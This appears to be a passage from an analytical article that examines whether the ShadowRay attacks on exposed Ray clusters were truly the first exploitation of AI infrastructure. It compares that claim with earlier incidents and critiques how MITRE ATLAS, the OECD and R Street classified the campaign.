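If Ray's missing login counts as a vulnerability, Oligo's wording separates the ShadowRay campaign from most of these earlier attacks. Microsoft blamed Kubeflow owners who had exposed an internal dashboard, and Aqua Security attributed most of the Jupyter break-ins to misconfiguration. Aqua saw an attacker try two known software flaws, but only to gain root access on Linux after entering through an open notebook.

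If Anyscale is right that the owners of exposed Ray clusters had misconfigured them, the attackers took advantage of misconfiguration, as in the Kubeflow attacks. Oligo's claim would then be wrong as worded, because the attackers did not use a vulnerability and Microsoft had reported the same kind of attack almost four years earlier.

Oligo has one good argument for treating Ray differently, which is that Ray had no built-in login. Its owners had to add protection from outside. By contrast, Weizman advised owners who needed a public Kubeflow dashboard to turn on authentication, and most of the notebooks that Aqua found online required a login. Blaming the software is therefore more reasonable in Ray's case, even though someone still had to open the port.

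Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the 2025 attackers "didn't need to exploit a vulnerability" because they used Ray's features as designed. The same is true of the 2024 campaign, which used the same interface. But the researchers also argued that the security community regards the missing login as a legitimate vulnerability, since ATT&CK, NVD and OSV all recognise it. Those listings don't settle the question, because the CVE record is marked as disputed and ATT&CK relies on Oligo's account.

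ShadowRay could still be the first reported campaign to exploit a flaw with its own CVE number in software built for AI workloads, since none of the earlier reports discussed here describes one. But the distinction is minor, because the attacks on Ray apparently began before the CVE became public, and attackers would have exploited the flaw the same way without a CVE number.

### Attacks on machines and attacks on models

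An attacker can break into the machines that run an AI model or make the model itself behave wrongly, which doesn't necessarily involve breaking into a computer. In a case from MITRE's ATLAS data, a man wearing wigs used forged driving licences to get past ID.me's automated identity checks, which compared the photo on a licence with a selfie. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. In another case, from December 2022, criminals altered company logos on fake websites to evade an image-recognition model that looked for phishing. The model missed the sites, but other parts of the detection system caught them.

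All the attacks that Oligo observed on Ray targeted the machines. The miners and reverse shells would have worked equally well on a cluster used for weather forecasts. The AI work made the clusters more valuable to attackers, but the attackers didn't need to know anything about the models. An intruder with the same access could have altered a model, but Oligo did not identify any case of this.

ATLAS's categories support this reading. MITRE divides attacks on AI systems into 16 tactics, or goals an attacker might have at each stage. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. The ShadowRay entry uses neither of the other two, which are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on one, for example by poisoning it or designing inputs to fool it.

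### How MITRE, the OECD and R Street described the campaign

MITRE added the campaign to ATLAS on 14 March 2025 as case study AML.CS0023, "ShadowRay: Hijacking Exposed Ray Clusters". It classed the case as an "incident", its label for real attacks, rather than an "exercise" by researchers. The entry's seven steps all describe what attackers "can" or "could" do. Four also mention something researchers found, such as tokens or miners, but the step in which attackers replace a company's models on Hugging Face does not.

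The entry's own description does not include the claim to be first, and the same catalogue contains an earlier incident involving AI software. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real component, which exposed sensitive information from their machines. That attack exploited the way Python's installer selects packages, so it is another precedent only if "AI infrastructure" includes the tools for installing AI software.

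The ATLAS entry on ShadowRay lists Oligo's research team as the reporter and dates the incident to 5 September 2023, a date that also comes from Oligo. The entry cites Anyscale, NVD and Protect AI as well, but credits only Oligo with discovering the attacks. It is therefore useful as a classification but does not independently confirm Oligo's account.

The OECD's monitor labels the campaign an "AI incident". An AI system wrote the explanation for that label, and a notice on the page warns against reporting the monitor's information as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry draws on nine news articles published between 26 and 28 March 2024, just after Oligo's disclosure. All nine repeat Oligo's findings and don't independently confirm them.

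The explanation is also weak. It treats Ray as an AI system whose "malfunction" caused harm, but Ray ran the attackers' jobs as designed.

*Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street Institute, calls the campaign "The First Known Attack Targeting AI Workloads" in its full title. The text qualifies this claim with "reportedly" and credits Oligo with the discovery. It states without a similar qualifier that the incident allowed attackers to "corrupt AI models".

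Some of the R Street Institute's lessons don't fit the case. It recommended installing security updates promptly, but no update added a login to Ray until November 2025. It also suggested that an attack on "the Ray cluster" could expose all of Ray's users, including Amazon, Spotify and OpenAI. But companies run separate clusters, so a break-in at one would not normally give an attacker access to another's. The institute's advice that AI developers apply traditional security measures from the start does fit, since a firewall rule would have kept the ShadowRay attackers out.
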